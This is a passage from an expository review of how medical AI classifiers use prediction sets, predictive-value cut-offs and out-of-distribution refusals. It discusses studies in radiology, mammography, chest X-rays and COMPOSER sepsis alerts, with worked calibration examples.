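Set size was a less reliable sign of unfamiliar images. When the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the tiles, the sets grew for only one of the three networks. When they gave the classifiers images of bone marrow cells, which belong to none of the four classes, the sets again grew for only one network, but a different one. A clinician therefore can't rely on large sets to show that a classifier has been given the wrong kind of tissue.

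### What people do with prediction sets

There are few controlled experiments on people. Two large ones tested members of the public on everyday tasks, and two smaller ones tested doctors, one of them using lists with no coverage target. Only one of the four used images altered to differ from the calibration data, and none tested a medical classifier that had been moved from one hospital to another.

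Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, recruited 600 people, 450 of them for the main experiment. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. For each task, 50 people worked without advice, 50 saw the classifier's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a prediction set with about the same coverage as the three labels. The sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

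People given prediction sets were more accurate than people given three labels on all three tasks. The differences were statistically significant and medium-sized, between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with three labels. Another 50 people, given slightly longer sets (2.77 labels on average instead of 2.49), were 56.9% accurate. Sets with a single label helped people most, and a stronger classifier helped partly because it produced more of them.

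On two of the three tasks, the classifier's first choice was more accurate than people using its advice. For objects that the classifier recognized poorly, people tended to do worse with its sets than without them. Participants chose an answer from the set about as often as the stated coverage, for example 92% of the time when told that coverage was 92%. This is sensible when the stated coverage is correct, but if doctors are told 92% at a hospital where real coverage is 75% and behave the same way, they will follow the sets too often.

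Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested prediction sets on shifted images. They assigned each of 600 people to receive no advice, the most probable label, the ten most probable labels, or a prediction set with a 95% coverage target. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from a list of 1,000 objects. Twelve of the photographs had severe blur, snow or frost added by computer, while the calibration images were clean.

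Across all images, people were right 41% of the time without advice, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with sets. On corrupted images that were still easy for the classifier, sets gave the lowest accuracy, 79.5% compared with 89.6% for one label. The table shows the corrupted images that were hard for the classifier, split into two groups by set size, with an average of 30 labels per set in one group and 91 in the other.

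| Advice | Accuracy, shorter sets | Advice contained the right label | Accuracy, longer sets | Advice contained the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | – | 52.2% | – |
| Most probable label | 16.9% | 0% | 40.9% | 10% |
| Ten most probable labels | 36.3% | 60% | 30.1% | 20% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% | 90% |

The sets helped most in the first group, where a single wrong label left people worse off than no advice. In the second group, people did as well alone as with a list of 91 labels. The sets for these images still contained the right label 90% of the time because they had grown so large. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether sets would help if that coverage fell, as it did in the retinal and prostate studies. A set drawn from a list of only two or five diseases cannot grow that much. Each group had only ten images, so the exact percentages depend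 on which images were chosen.

Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people did better when they had to pick an answer from the set than when they could choose freely. Requiring doctors to choose from the set would be dangerous at a new site. If 22% of the sets omit the true diagnosis, the doctors will misdiagnose at least 22% of patients, however obvious the disease.

The evidence from doctors is more limited. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, asked 62 cardiologists to read electrocardiograms with simulated advice that gave either one diagnosis or a set. Cardiologists were more accurate with sets than with single diagnoses, by 0.53 standard deviations in complex cases and by 0.67 among those with less than ten years of experience. Written explanations improved accuracy further. The experiment supports giving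 advice as sets, but because the advice was simulated, it doesn't show how doctors respond when a real classifier's coverage falls.

A longer list isn't always better for doctors, however. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and others saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. The advice was a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

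The list raised radiologists' accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points over no advice (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0), while the step-by-step reasoning raised it by 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2). The step-by-step advice gave the right diagnosis in 80% of cases. The list also included it in 80% but put it first in only 65%, so radiologists had to find it among five candidates. Every list had five entries, so its length could not show which cases were hard. This may be one reason the lists helped less than the sets of varying size in the other experiments.

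## Abstention rules that promise a predictive value

*Selective classification* directly controls how often a classifier's single-label answers are right, which a coverage target does not determine. The classifier answers only when its confidence passes a cut-off and leaves the rest to a person. The developer chooses the cut-off to keep the error rate among answered cases below a limit. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed how to guarantee an error rate for neural networks on the cases they answer. The method works with any confidence score, but a score that ranks cases badly leaves more of them unanswered.

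When there are two possible answers, the developer can set one limit for positive calls and another for negative calls. The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive calls that are correct, and the *negative predictive value* is the same share for negative calls. A developer might promise a negative predictive value of at least 98%, meaning that at most 2 in 100 patients called healthy have the disease.

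### Choosing the cut-offs

The developer needs local labelled cases and four steps:

1. Fix a short list of candidate cut-offs before looking at the local diagnoses.
2. For each cut-off, count the cases it would answer (m) and the wrong answers among them (k).
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate from m and k.
4. Among the cut-offs whose bound is within the limit, take the one that answers the most cases. If none qualifies, the classifier answers nothing.

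The bound in step 3 is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in m cases would occur with a small chosen probability δ′. It equals the 1 − δ′ quantile of the Beta(k + 1, m − k) distribution. When k = 0, it simplifies to 1 − δ′^(1/m).

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled X-rays, 110 of which show a disease. It wants a negative predictive value of at least 98% and a positive predictive value of at least 80%, and it accepts a 5% chance that at least one of these promises is false. It tries five cut-offs for negative calls and five for positive ones, so each of the ten bounds gets a δ′ of 0.5%. The table shows the negative calls.

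| Call negative if the probability of disease is below | Cases called negative | Diseased among them | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.10 | 650 | 4 | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.15 | 720 | 8 | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.20 | 770 | 14 | 1.8% | 3.5% |

All five observed error rates are below 2%, but only the first three upper bounds are, so the hospital picks a cut-off of 0.10 for negative calls. For positive calls, a cut-off of 0.90 gives 60 calls with 3 errors and an upper bound of 17.1%, which is within the 20% limit. Lowering the cut-off to 0.80 gives 80 calls with 8 errors and raises the bound to 21.7%, which exceeds the limit, so the hospital uses 0.90. The finished rule calls 650 patients negative and 60 positive, and leaves 290 to a radiologist.

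Splitting the 5% ten ways is simple but makes the bounds looser than necessary. The hospital can instead test the cut-offs on each side in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. Each side can then use a δ′ of 2.5% for every test. In the example, this lowers the bound for a positive cut-off of 0.80 to 18.8%, so the hospital can use that cut-off and answer 20 more cases.

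A test on everyday photographs shows why it is harder to certify a cut-off when there are many candidates and few cases. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network that was wrong on 7.1% of its test images and compared five confidence scores at an error limit of 5%. The design covered 315 combinations of score, cut-off and sample size, so each bound got a δ′ of about 0.00016. With 1,000 calibration images, the best-performing score answered 84.8% of test images and was wrong on 2.05% of those, far below 5% because the bound is cautious. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores could not certify any cut-off. At that δ′, even a cut-off with no errors must answer at least 171 calibration images to pass.

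Using the loosest cut-off whose observed error rate meets the limit allows more cases to be answered, but it favours cut-offs whose error rates were low by chance on the calibration cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses this shortcut and derives an accuracy guarantee from its *stability*, or how little the result changes when one case is added or removed. The Harvard method in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* also gives a guarantee for the selected patients. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong calls among patients selected for immediate action, and returns prediction sets for everyone else.

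### Prevalence changes the predictive value

The guarantee assumes that future patients come from the same population as the labelled ones. Predictive values are especially sensitive to prevalence, which can change them even when the images, the classifier and its errors within each class stay the same.

In the example, the rule calls 4 of 110 diseased patients and 646 of 890 healthy ones negative. At a hospital where 40% of patients have the disease, the same rates give about 15 diseased and 435 healthy patients among every 450 negative calls, so the negative predictive value falls from 99.4% to 96.8%, below the promised 98%. At a hospital where 2% have the disease, the positive predictive value falls from 95% to about 76%, below the promised 80%. A hospital therefore has to choose its cut-offs on its own cases, or at least on cases with the same mix of patients.

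### Head CT scans in Boston

A study at Massachusetts General Hospital applied this procedure, in the form given by *Learn then Test* (2021), to a network that looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. In routine use the network also picked up tumours and other serious abnormalities, so the researchers counted any major abnormality as positive. The network gives a probability for each slice of a scan, and a second, simpler model combines these into one probability per exam.

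The researchers used two sets of exams. A neuroradiologist with more than 30 years of experience examined every scan in the smaller set of 827. For the larger set of 9,122, a program extracted the diagnoses from the written radiology reports and a senior neuroradiologist checked the results. The researchers chose the cut-offs using 3,000 exams from the larger set, then tested the rule on the rest of that set and on the smaller one.

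A single cut-off with no abstention gave a negative predictive value of 95% but a positive predictive value of only 55%, with 233 false positives. With targets of 90% for the positive predictive value and 95% for the negative, the rule abstained on 14% of exams and produced 8 false positives, for a positive predictive value of 95%.

By these figures, the new rule also flagged only about half as many of the truly abnormal scans outright. If the network's 233 false positives were 45% of its positive calls, it made about 520 positive calls, about 285 of them correct. If the new rule's 8 false positives were 5% of its positive calls, it made about 160, about 150 of them correct. The remaining abnormal scans must have gone to the radiologists as uncertain or been called negative. For a tool meant to move urgent scans to the front of the queue, that loss matters as much as the drop in false alarms.

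A neuroradiologist designed the comparison rule by hand. It labeled a scan positive if at least three slices had a probability of 0.9 or more, negative if at most one slice exceeded 0.6, and uncertain otherwise. Its positive predictive value was 0.92 on the smaller set and 0.70 on the larger one, while its negative predictive value was 0.94 on the smaller set and 0.96 on the larger one. The researchers present the drop in positive predictive value as the kind of shift that local calibration should correct.

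The calibrated rule met its targets for both positive and negative predictive value on the larger set, which had supplied its calibration cases. On the smaller, carefully labelled set, it met the positive target but fell below the negative one. The researchers attribute this to the larger set's labels, which count abnormalities that the written reports missed as negatives, so negative calls seemed more reliable during calibration than they were.

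The hand-made rule's results fit this explanation well. If the reports recorded only three quarters of the real abnormalities, a rule with a true positive predictive value of 0.92 and a true negative predictive value of 0.94 would appear to have values of 0.69 and 0.955, almost exactly what the researchers measured on the larger set. Lower prevalence alone would not fit, because a drop large enough to cut the positive predictive value from 0.92 to 0.70 would also have raised the negative one to about 0.99. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with the local labels, and a hospital that calibrates on its old reports will treat the abnormalities they omitted as normal.

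Both sets of scans and the network's training data came from the same hospital system. The study tested a change in labelling and probably in patients, but not a move to a new hospital.

### Lung-cancer patients released without review

Some triage systems derive their decisions from prediction sets instead. Li and colleagues examined how this affects patients when they audited two models that predict death from lung cancer within two years. Their system *releases* a patient whose set is {survives}, *flags* one whose set is {dies}, and *defers* one whose set contains both labels or neither. A person reviews both flagged and deferred patients, so the review rate is one minus the release rate. The dangerous error is releasing a patient who then dies.

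Overall coverage limits this error only weakly. At a 90% target, the lower bound given earlier, max(0, 1 − α/π) for a death rate of π, guarantees coverage of only 56% of deaths in this cohort.

The models were trained on a different cohort, in which 59.8% of patients died, so their probabilities of death were too high for the new patients. Li and colleagues used 31 of the 123 new patients to correct the probabilities, 31 to compute the threshold and the remaining 61 to check the decisions, and they repeated the split 200 times. The correction multiplies every patient's odds of death by one factor, chosen so that the average probability matches the observed death rate.

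The table gives the average results on the held-out patients for the model based on clinical data, at a 90% target.

| Method | Patients sent to review | Share of deaths released without review |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, uncorrected | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds for deaths and survivors | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction did well on the usual measures, cutting review by more than half while overall coverage barely moved, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But in a typical split, the corrected system released about 35 of the 61 held-out patients, and about five of those died. The death rate among released patients was 14.8%, compared with 22.8% in the whole cohort.

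Before the correction, the sets covered every death, so all the misses were survivors whom the system flagged as likely to die. After the correction, the sets covered 61.0% of deaths, almost the lowest coverage possible when 9% of all sets miss, so nearly all the misses were patients who died.

This happened because both outcomes shared one threshold. Lowering all the predicted probabilities of death gave low nonconformity scores to survivors, who made up three quarters of the calibration patients. The largest scores belonged to patients who had died despite a low predicted risk, and with a 90% target the threshold could exclude some of them. New patients with similarly low predicted risks then got {survives} and were cleared to leave, including some who would die.

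The correction isn't always the cause of these errors. With the second model, which used measurements from the scans, the system released 41% of the patients who died, both before and after the correction. Weighting the calibration cases by diagnosis did worse on that model, releasing 92% of all patients and 84.5% of those who died.

Separate thresholds protected the patients who died by sending almost everyone to review. A 90% target needs at least nine deaths among the calibration patients, and the 31 patients used here included about seven on average. In 77% of splits there were fewer than nine, so every prediction set contained "dies" and the system could not release anyone. The correction makes no difference here because it preserves the order of scores within each class.

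Li and colleagues attribute the high review rate to this shortage, but judging by their own figures, it is only part of the reason. When they increased the calibration group to 61 patients, the chance of having too few deaths fell to 1%, but 85% of patients still went to review. With about 14 deaths, the threshold is still the score of the patient whose death the model least expected. The model also ranked patients only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69, so no threshold could release many patients safely.

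A predictive-value rule would have been stricter on the same data. With 31 labelled patients, even a cut-off that released all of them without a single death would leave an upper bound of 9.2% on the death rate among released patients, at 95% confidence, so the hospital could not justify promising a negative predictive value above about 91%. Promising 95% would take at least 59 released patients with no deaths.

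### Mammograms that the computer leaves to radiologists

Negative predictive value is a poor target in breast screening. Screening in Germany detects cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women screened, so software that called every mammogram normal would have a negative predictive value of about 99.4%. Developers of screening systems therefore usually set the cut-off by sensitivity, the share of cancers that the rule doesn't clear as normal.

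Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested such a system from the German company Vara, which funded the study and employed several of the researchers. A low score marks the exam as normal, a very high score triggers a warning called the safety net, and the radiologist decides everything in between. The researchers trained the network and chose the cut-offs on mammograms from six German screening sites, then applied the same cut-offs to 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two other sites.

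The table shows the simulated results at those two sites for four settings of the "normal" cut-off, with the warning set at 98% specificity. The single radiologist's figures come from the original readings.

| Sensitivity of the "normal" cut-off when chosen | Exams correctly cleared as normal | Sensitivity, radiologist plus system | Specificity, radiologist plus system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
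| 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Single radiologist, no system | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |

When the system had to decide every exam at the new sites, it did worse than the radiologist on both measures (84.6% and 91.3%). Using the same network but leaving uncertain exams to the radiologist gave better results than the radiologist alone. The cut-offs also transferred well. The 97% setting cleared 60.7% of exams at the original sites and 63.0% at the new ones.

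The simulation assumed that radiologists accept every automatic decision. It included only cancers found by screening, so a cancer missed by both human readers could not count against the system. All eight sites belonged to one national programme with common rules for reading and quality control.

A later version went into routine use, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites with machines from five manufacturers. The developers had set the cut-offs on earlier German data to mark about 60% of exams as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In practice, the system marked 56.7% as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%, so it gave no prediction for about 42%.

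Radiologists still read every exam. After adjustment for differences between readers, those using the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The women were not randomly assigned. Radiologists chose exam by exam whether to use the system, and some used it mainly for exams it had already marked as normal. The adjustment aims to remove the resulting bias.

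Doctors diagnosed 45 cancers among the 262,055 exams marked normal, or 1.6% of all the cancers found. This is encouraging for a fixed cut-off used at a dozen sites, but it counts only cancers that someone noticed. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams marked normal, compared with 30 seconds on those without a prediction. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-marked exams when at least one reader used the software and 2.3 when neither did. The difference is near the limit of what chance would produce. The readers' habits could explain it, but so could the "normal" mark making them less attentive. Cancers that surface between screening rounds would settle the question, but the study's follow-up was too short to include them.

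Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the exams marked normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the system, and recalls 15% lower.

A fixed cut-off performed much worse in London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system at 12 sites belonging to two screening services, where its output didn't affect care. The system gives a verdict on every exam it can process, but the verdict also depends on a cut-off, which the researchers had set on mammograms from around 2016. In 2023 the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

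The system ranked the images as well as before (AUROC 0.98 in both periods). Only the cut-off no longer fit, and the researchers reset it after about two weeks. Differences between mammography machines may have contributed. In the earlier data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. A predictive-value guarantee calculated on the 2016 images would not have applied in 2023 for the same reason.

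The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study that measured a network's uncertainty separately from its probability of cancer. The researchers used half of 41,469 past exams from Utrecht to choose the cut-offs and the other half to test them. The computer alone decided the 38% of exams on which it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. Recall and cancer detection were almost the same as when two radiologists read every exam (23.6 against 23.9 recalls and 6.6 against 6.7 cancers per 1,000 exams). The network's AUROC was 0.96 on the certain exams and 0.87 on the others. All the exams came from one screening programme in one city, so the result doesn't show whether the uncertainty cut-off would work elsewhere.

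*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* scored 122,969 past Norwegian exams from 1 to 10. Clearing scores 1 to 5 without a human reader would have halved the reading and lowered detection from 0.61% to 0.60%. Clearing scores 1 to 9 would have lowered it to 0.53%, missing about 100 cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of such studies by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, concludes that triage consistently halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection.

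### Chest X-rays signed off as normal

Chest X-ray systems usually sign off only the X-rays they classify as normal with high confidence and leave the rest to a radiologist. Abnormal findings are common on chest X-rays, so the negative predictive value is more informative than in breast screening.

In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system silently for a year at five hospital sites in the British National Health Service. The system called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) normal, with a negative predictive value of 94%, so about 750 of the normal calls disagreed with the radiologists' reports.

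Many of those disagreements arose because a language program had misread the reports when extracting the diagnoses. The researchers excluded 412 such cases. If all 412 were among the normal calls, the negative predictive value was about 97%. These extraction errors made the system look worse than it was, whereas in the head-CT study the labels from reports made the negative calls look safer than they were.

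Experts then reviewed the remaining disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle or hidden behind other structures. Storey and colleagues report the rate as 0.05% of all X-rays. A hospital deciding whether to trust the sign-offs needs the rate among X-rays called normal, which is 0.25%.

A British evaluation of another product, ChestLink, gave similar figures. According to *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the system signed off 9,821 X-rays. Clinicians had reported abnormalities in 426 of them (4.3%), and the abnormalities were clinically significant in 15 (0.15%).

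The share of X-rays that a system can sign off depends on which patients are X-rayed. In an earlier Danish evaluation, described in RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, the system did best on outpatients, identifying normal X-rays at a rate of 11.6%. At a hospital whose X-rays mostly come from wards and emergency rooms, it would sign off a smaller share under the same error limit.

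## Refusing patients or images unlike the training data

The cut-offs in the last section all use the classifier's own confidence. They catch cases where the probabilities are split between known diagnoses, but they miss confident errors, such as the melanoma that a new camera makes look like an ordinary mole. Developers can also measure how closely the input resembles the training cases, regardless of the diagnosis, and have the software give no answer when the resemblance is too weak. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*.

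The two kinds of abstention call for different responses. A sharp photograph that gets 0.55 for naevus and 0.45 for melanoma is familiar but ambiguous, and a biopsy can settle the diagnosis. If someone photographs a curtain by mistake, the classifier still divides its probability among the same skin diseases, and the clinic needs a new photograph. Low confidence is at best an indirect sign that an image is unlike the training data. It flagged most of the rare tissue in the prostate study, but most of the cervical-cell networks missed the bone marrow cells.

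### How COMPOSER tests a patient

The program COMPOSER estimates every hour whether a patient in an emergency department or intensive care unit will soon develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) gave it a third output besides "alarm" and "no alarm": *indeterminate*, which it returns when the patient's data are too unlike a stored collection of examples.

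The inputs are 34 vital signs and laboratory values, their recent trends, and six other facts such as age. Many values are hours old, because nobody repeats every blood test every hour. COMPOSER multiplies each value by a factor that shrinks with its age,

f = 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + exp(−a²δ/24))),

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and a is a constant that the network learns for each variable. With a = 1, a fresh value keeps its full size, a day-old value keeps 54% of it and a three-day-old value 9%. The researchers rescale each variable so that its average is zero, so an old value drifts towards the average. The network can then take the age of a measurement into account without learning that frequently tested patients are the sick ones, a pattern that differs between hospitals.

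A small neural network compresses these inputs into 40 numbers, called the *representation* of that patient at that hour. The researchers stored two equally sized sets of representations from the training patients, one from septic hours and one from non-septic hours. COMPOSER compares each new representation with both sets.

The nonconformity score here measures how badly the new patient fits a collection, instead of how badly a diagnosis fits the classifier's output. It is minus the sum of the *cosine similarities* between the new representation and all the stored ones. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Every stored example gets a score in the same way, and then

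p = (number of stored examples that score at least as high as the new patient) / (number of stored examples).

Suppose each collection holds 1,000 examples. If 30 septic examples score at least as high as the new patient, p is 0.03, below the limit of 0.05, so the patient doesn't fit the septic collection. If 120 non-septic examples score at least as high, p is 0.12 and the patient fits the non-septic collection. The patient needs to fit only one collection for the last part of the network to compute the risk of sepsis. A patient who fits only the non-septic collection can still get a high risk score and set off an alarm, because the test determines only whether COMPOSER gives an answer.

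### What the test can miss

The sum of the similarities depends only on how close the new representation lies to the average direction of the collection. If 97 of 100 stored examples point one way and three point at right angles to them, a new patient identical to those three gets a p of 0.03. COMPOSER then refuses the patient if the other collection gives no better fit, even though the training data contained identical patients. Doubling every number in a representation leaves p unchanged, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

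The ranking argument limits how often a test like this refuses familiar patients. If new patients and stored examples came from the same stream, about 5% of septic patients would fail the septic test and about 5% of non-septic patients would fail the non-septic test. The argument does not limit how many unfamiliar patients pass, which depends on whether the representation preserves what makes them unfamiliar.

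Even the limit on false refusals doesn't hold for COMPOSER, because Shashikumar and colleagues selected its stored examples from the training data. They tried different cutoffs for how much data an example could lack and how badly the network could misjudge it, and kept the cutoffs that gave the best accuracy, with extra weight on catching sepsis. "Indeterminate" therefore means that a patient is unlike the selected examples, which are a narrower group than the training patients as a whole.

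### Refusals and false alarms at two hospital systems

The researchers trained COMPOSER on patients from the University of California San Diego (UCSD) and tested it on six cohorts, three from intensive care and three from emergency departments. In each setting, one cohort consisted of UCSD patients set aside at random, one of later UCSD patients, and one of patients from Emory University Hospital (Hospital B in the study). The table gives the lowest and highest share of patient-hours that COMPOSER refused.

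| Setting | Non-septic hours refused | Septic hours refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, three cohorts | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments, three cohorts | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

COMPOSER refused at least 24.6% of non-septic hours in intensive care, about five times the nominal 5%, even for patients from the hospitals whose data trained it. One would expect this because its stored examples were chosen to exclude patchy records. It refused almost the same share at Hospital B as at the training hospitals. Either the patients there were similar or the test did not detect the differences, so a stable refusal rate would be weak evidence that nothing has changed.

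COMPOSER refuses one septic hour in eight, but the danger is reduced because it makes a new prediction attempt each hour. In the median cohort, it refused every septic hour for only 1.1% of septic patients. A patient with only one photograph or X-ray doesn't get repeated attempts.

The design's main claimed benefit is fewer false alarms. Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network at Hospital B, and with the records company Epic's commercial sepsis alert on later UCSD patients.

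| Test | False alarms per patient-hour, COMPOSER | False alarms per patient-hour, other model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital B, intensive care, plain network | 0.043 | 0.296 |
| Hospital B, emergency, plain network | 0.038 | 0.172 |
| UCSD, intensive care, Epic alert | 0.029 | 0.132 |
| UCSD, emergency, Epic alert | 0.047 | 0.05 |

In a 20-bed intensive care unit, 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour is about 142 a day, and 0.043 is about 21. But this reduction can't be attributed to the refusals alone. The plain network had layers of the same size as COMPOSER's but lacked the step that shrinks old measurements. COMPOSER's training also included a domain classifier, a component that usually pushes a network to learn similar representations across sites.

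If false alarms were spread evenly over the non-septic hours, refusing 28% of those hours would remove about 28% of the false alarms, but the measured reduction was 85%. The refused hours may have produced more than their share of false alarms, because missing data can cause spurious scores. Testing this would require running the same network with the refusal step switched off, but the three models the researchers used for comparison were all different networks or products.

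The size of the gain is also uncertain because the false alarm reduction and the positive predictive value are evidently based on different ways of counting alarms. In Hospital B's intensive care units, COMPOSER's positive predictive value was 24.3%, compared with 23.0% for the plain network. If both models caught the same number of septic hours, 85% fewer false alarms should have raised that value from 23% to about 67%. A nurse might therefore notice a smaller improvement than the table suggests.

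A patient with few recent measurements can get a low risk score because the gaps look like average values. Calling the result indeterminate avoids that false reassurance, but Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat such a patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest sorting indeterminate results by cause, so that one due to missing data could prompt the nurse to order tests.

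### Before and after in two emergency departments

UCSD turned on COMPOSER in its two emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient's risk crossed the threshold, the nurse who opened the chart saw an alert and could notify a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

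Hospital mortality was 10.3% before the alerts and 9.5% after, a difference of 0.8 points that chance would often produce with this many patients. The main result is a fall of 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) relative to a forecast. Boussina and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the earlier months, adjusting for season, crowding, age, illness severity and COVID-19, and estimated that 11.4% would have died without the alerts. The result therefore depends on the accuracy of the forecast, in which the effect of winter was estimated from only two winters, both during the pandemic.

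The fall was statistically significant at the safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little access to other care, but not at the more specialised one. This doesn't by itself show that the alerts worked better at the safety-net hospital, since each site had fewer patients than the two combined.

Other findings are consistent with a real benefit. Staff completed the recommended package of sepsis care for 53.4% of patients, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. Nurses chose "will notify MD immediately" for about 55% of alerts, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. Each nurse saw only about 1.65 alerts per month.

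A change in who counts as septic could also lower mortality. Patients counted as septic only if staff ordered blood cultures and at least four days of antibiotics. If the alerts led doctors to do this for milder infections, the count would include more patients who were likely to survive. The number of septic patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, though winter could explain that. Their median score for organ damage was the same before and after, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

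A before-and-after design can show that deaths fell below a forecast when the alerts began. Because no comparable department went without the software, the study can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the months of staff training before them or anything else that changed that winter. Boussina and colleagues also did not study patients without sepsis, who might have received needless antibiotics. The study did not test refusal itself, because everyone got the same program, or a move to a new site, because UCSD had supplied the training data.

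### A language model for the doubtful cases

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, which addresses doubt between diagnoses. It keeps the conformity test for unfamiliar patients and adds Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight language model, for familiar patients with risk scores between 0.5 and 0.75. Mixtral searches the doctors' notes for signs such as fever or fluid in the lungs. A formula then ranks the likelihood of severe sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it. The alert fires if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

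The researchers ran the system silently on 754 emergency visits in 2024. Sensitivity stayed at 70.8%, while positive predictive value rose from 25.1% to 58.2% and false alarms fell from 0.034 to 0.0086 per patient-hour.

The scoring rules favoured the new version. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if severe sepsis ranked among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. The improvement would probably be smaller if the same rule applied to both groups. The test also can't show any effect on patients, because nobody saw the alerts.

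Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of COMPOSER's alerts. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) used COMPOSER's scores to sort patients by their risk of sepsis rather than to issue alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts and found only three that measured results in practice. One was a randomised trial in Thailand of a system other than COMPOSER, in which 68% of septic patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care.

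COMPOSER also does not seem to have regulatory clearance, although competing products do. The US FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024. Medical Device Network has since reported clearance for part of TREWS, a sepsis monitor that began at Johns Hopkins University.

### Photographs too poor to grade

Image software often has a simpler check, a filter that rejects pictures too poor to grade. The filter doesn't test whether an image resembles the training data, so it can accept a sharp photograph from an unfamiliar camera and reject a blurred one even if the training data contained many like it.

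The best-known field test was in Thailand, where Google put a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in the earlier grading studies, in 11 clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used it. They report that clinics with few resources could not always produce photographs that met the system's quality thresholds.

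The MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system in the study rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures, and they were frustrated when the system rejected a picture they thought showed a healthy eye.

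Rejection rates vary widely. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports rates of 8% to 39% of images in the Thai programme. In the United States, researchers at Temple University compared nine primary care practices with two eye clinics. The Hospitalist reports that 42.5% of the primary care photographs were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those from the eye clinics. Some showed the patient's eyelid or the curtains, even though all the camera operators had been trained.

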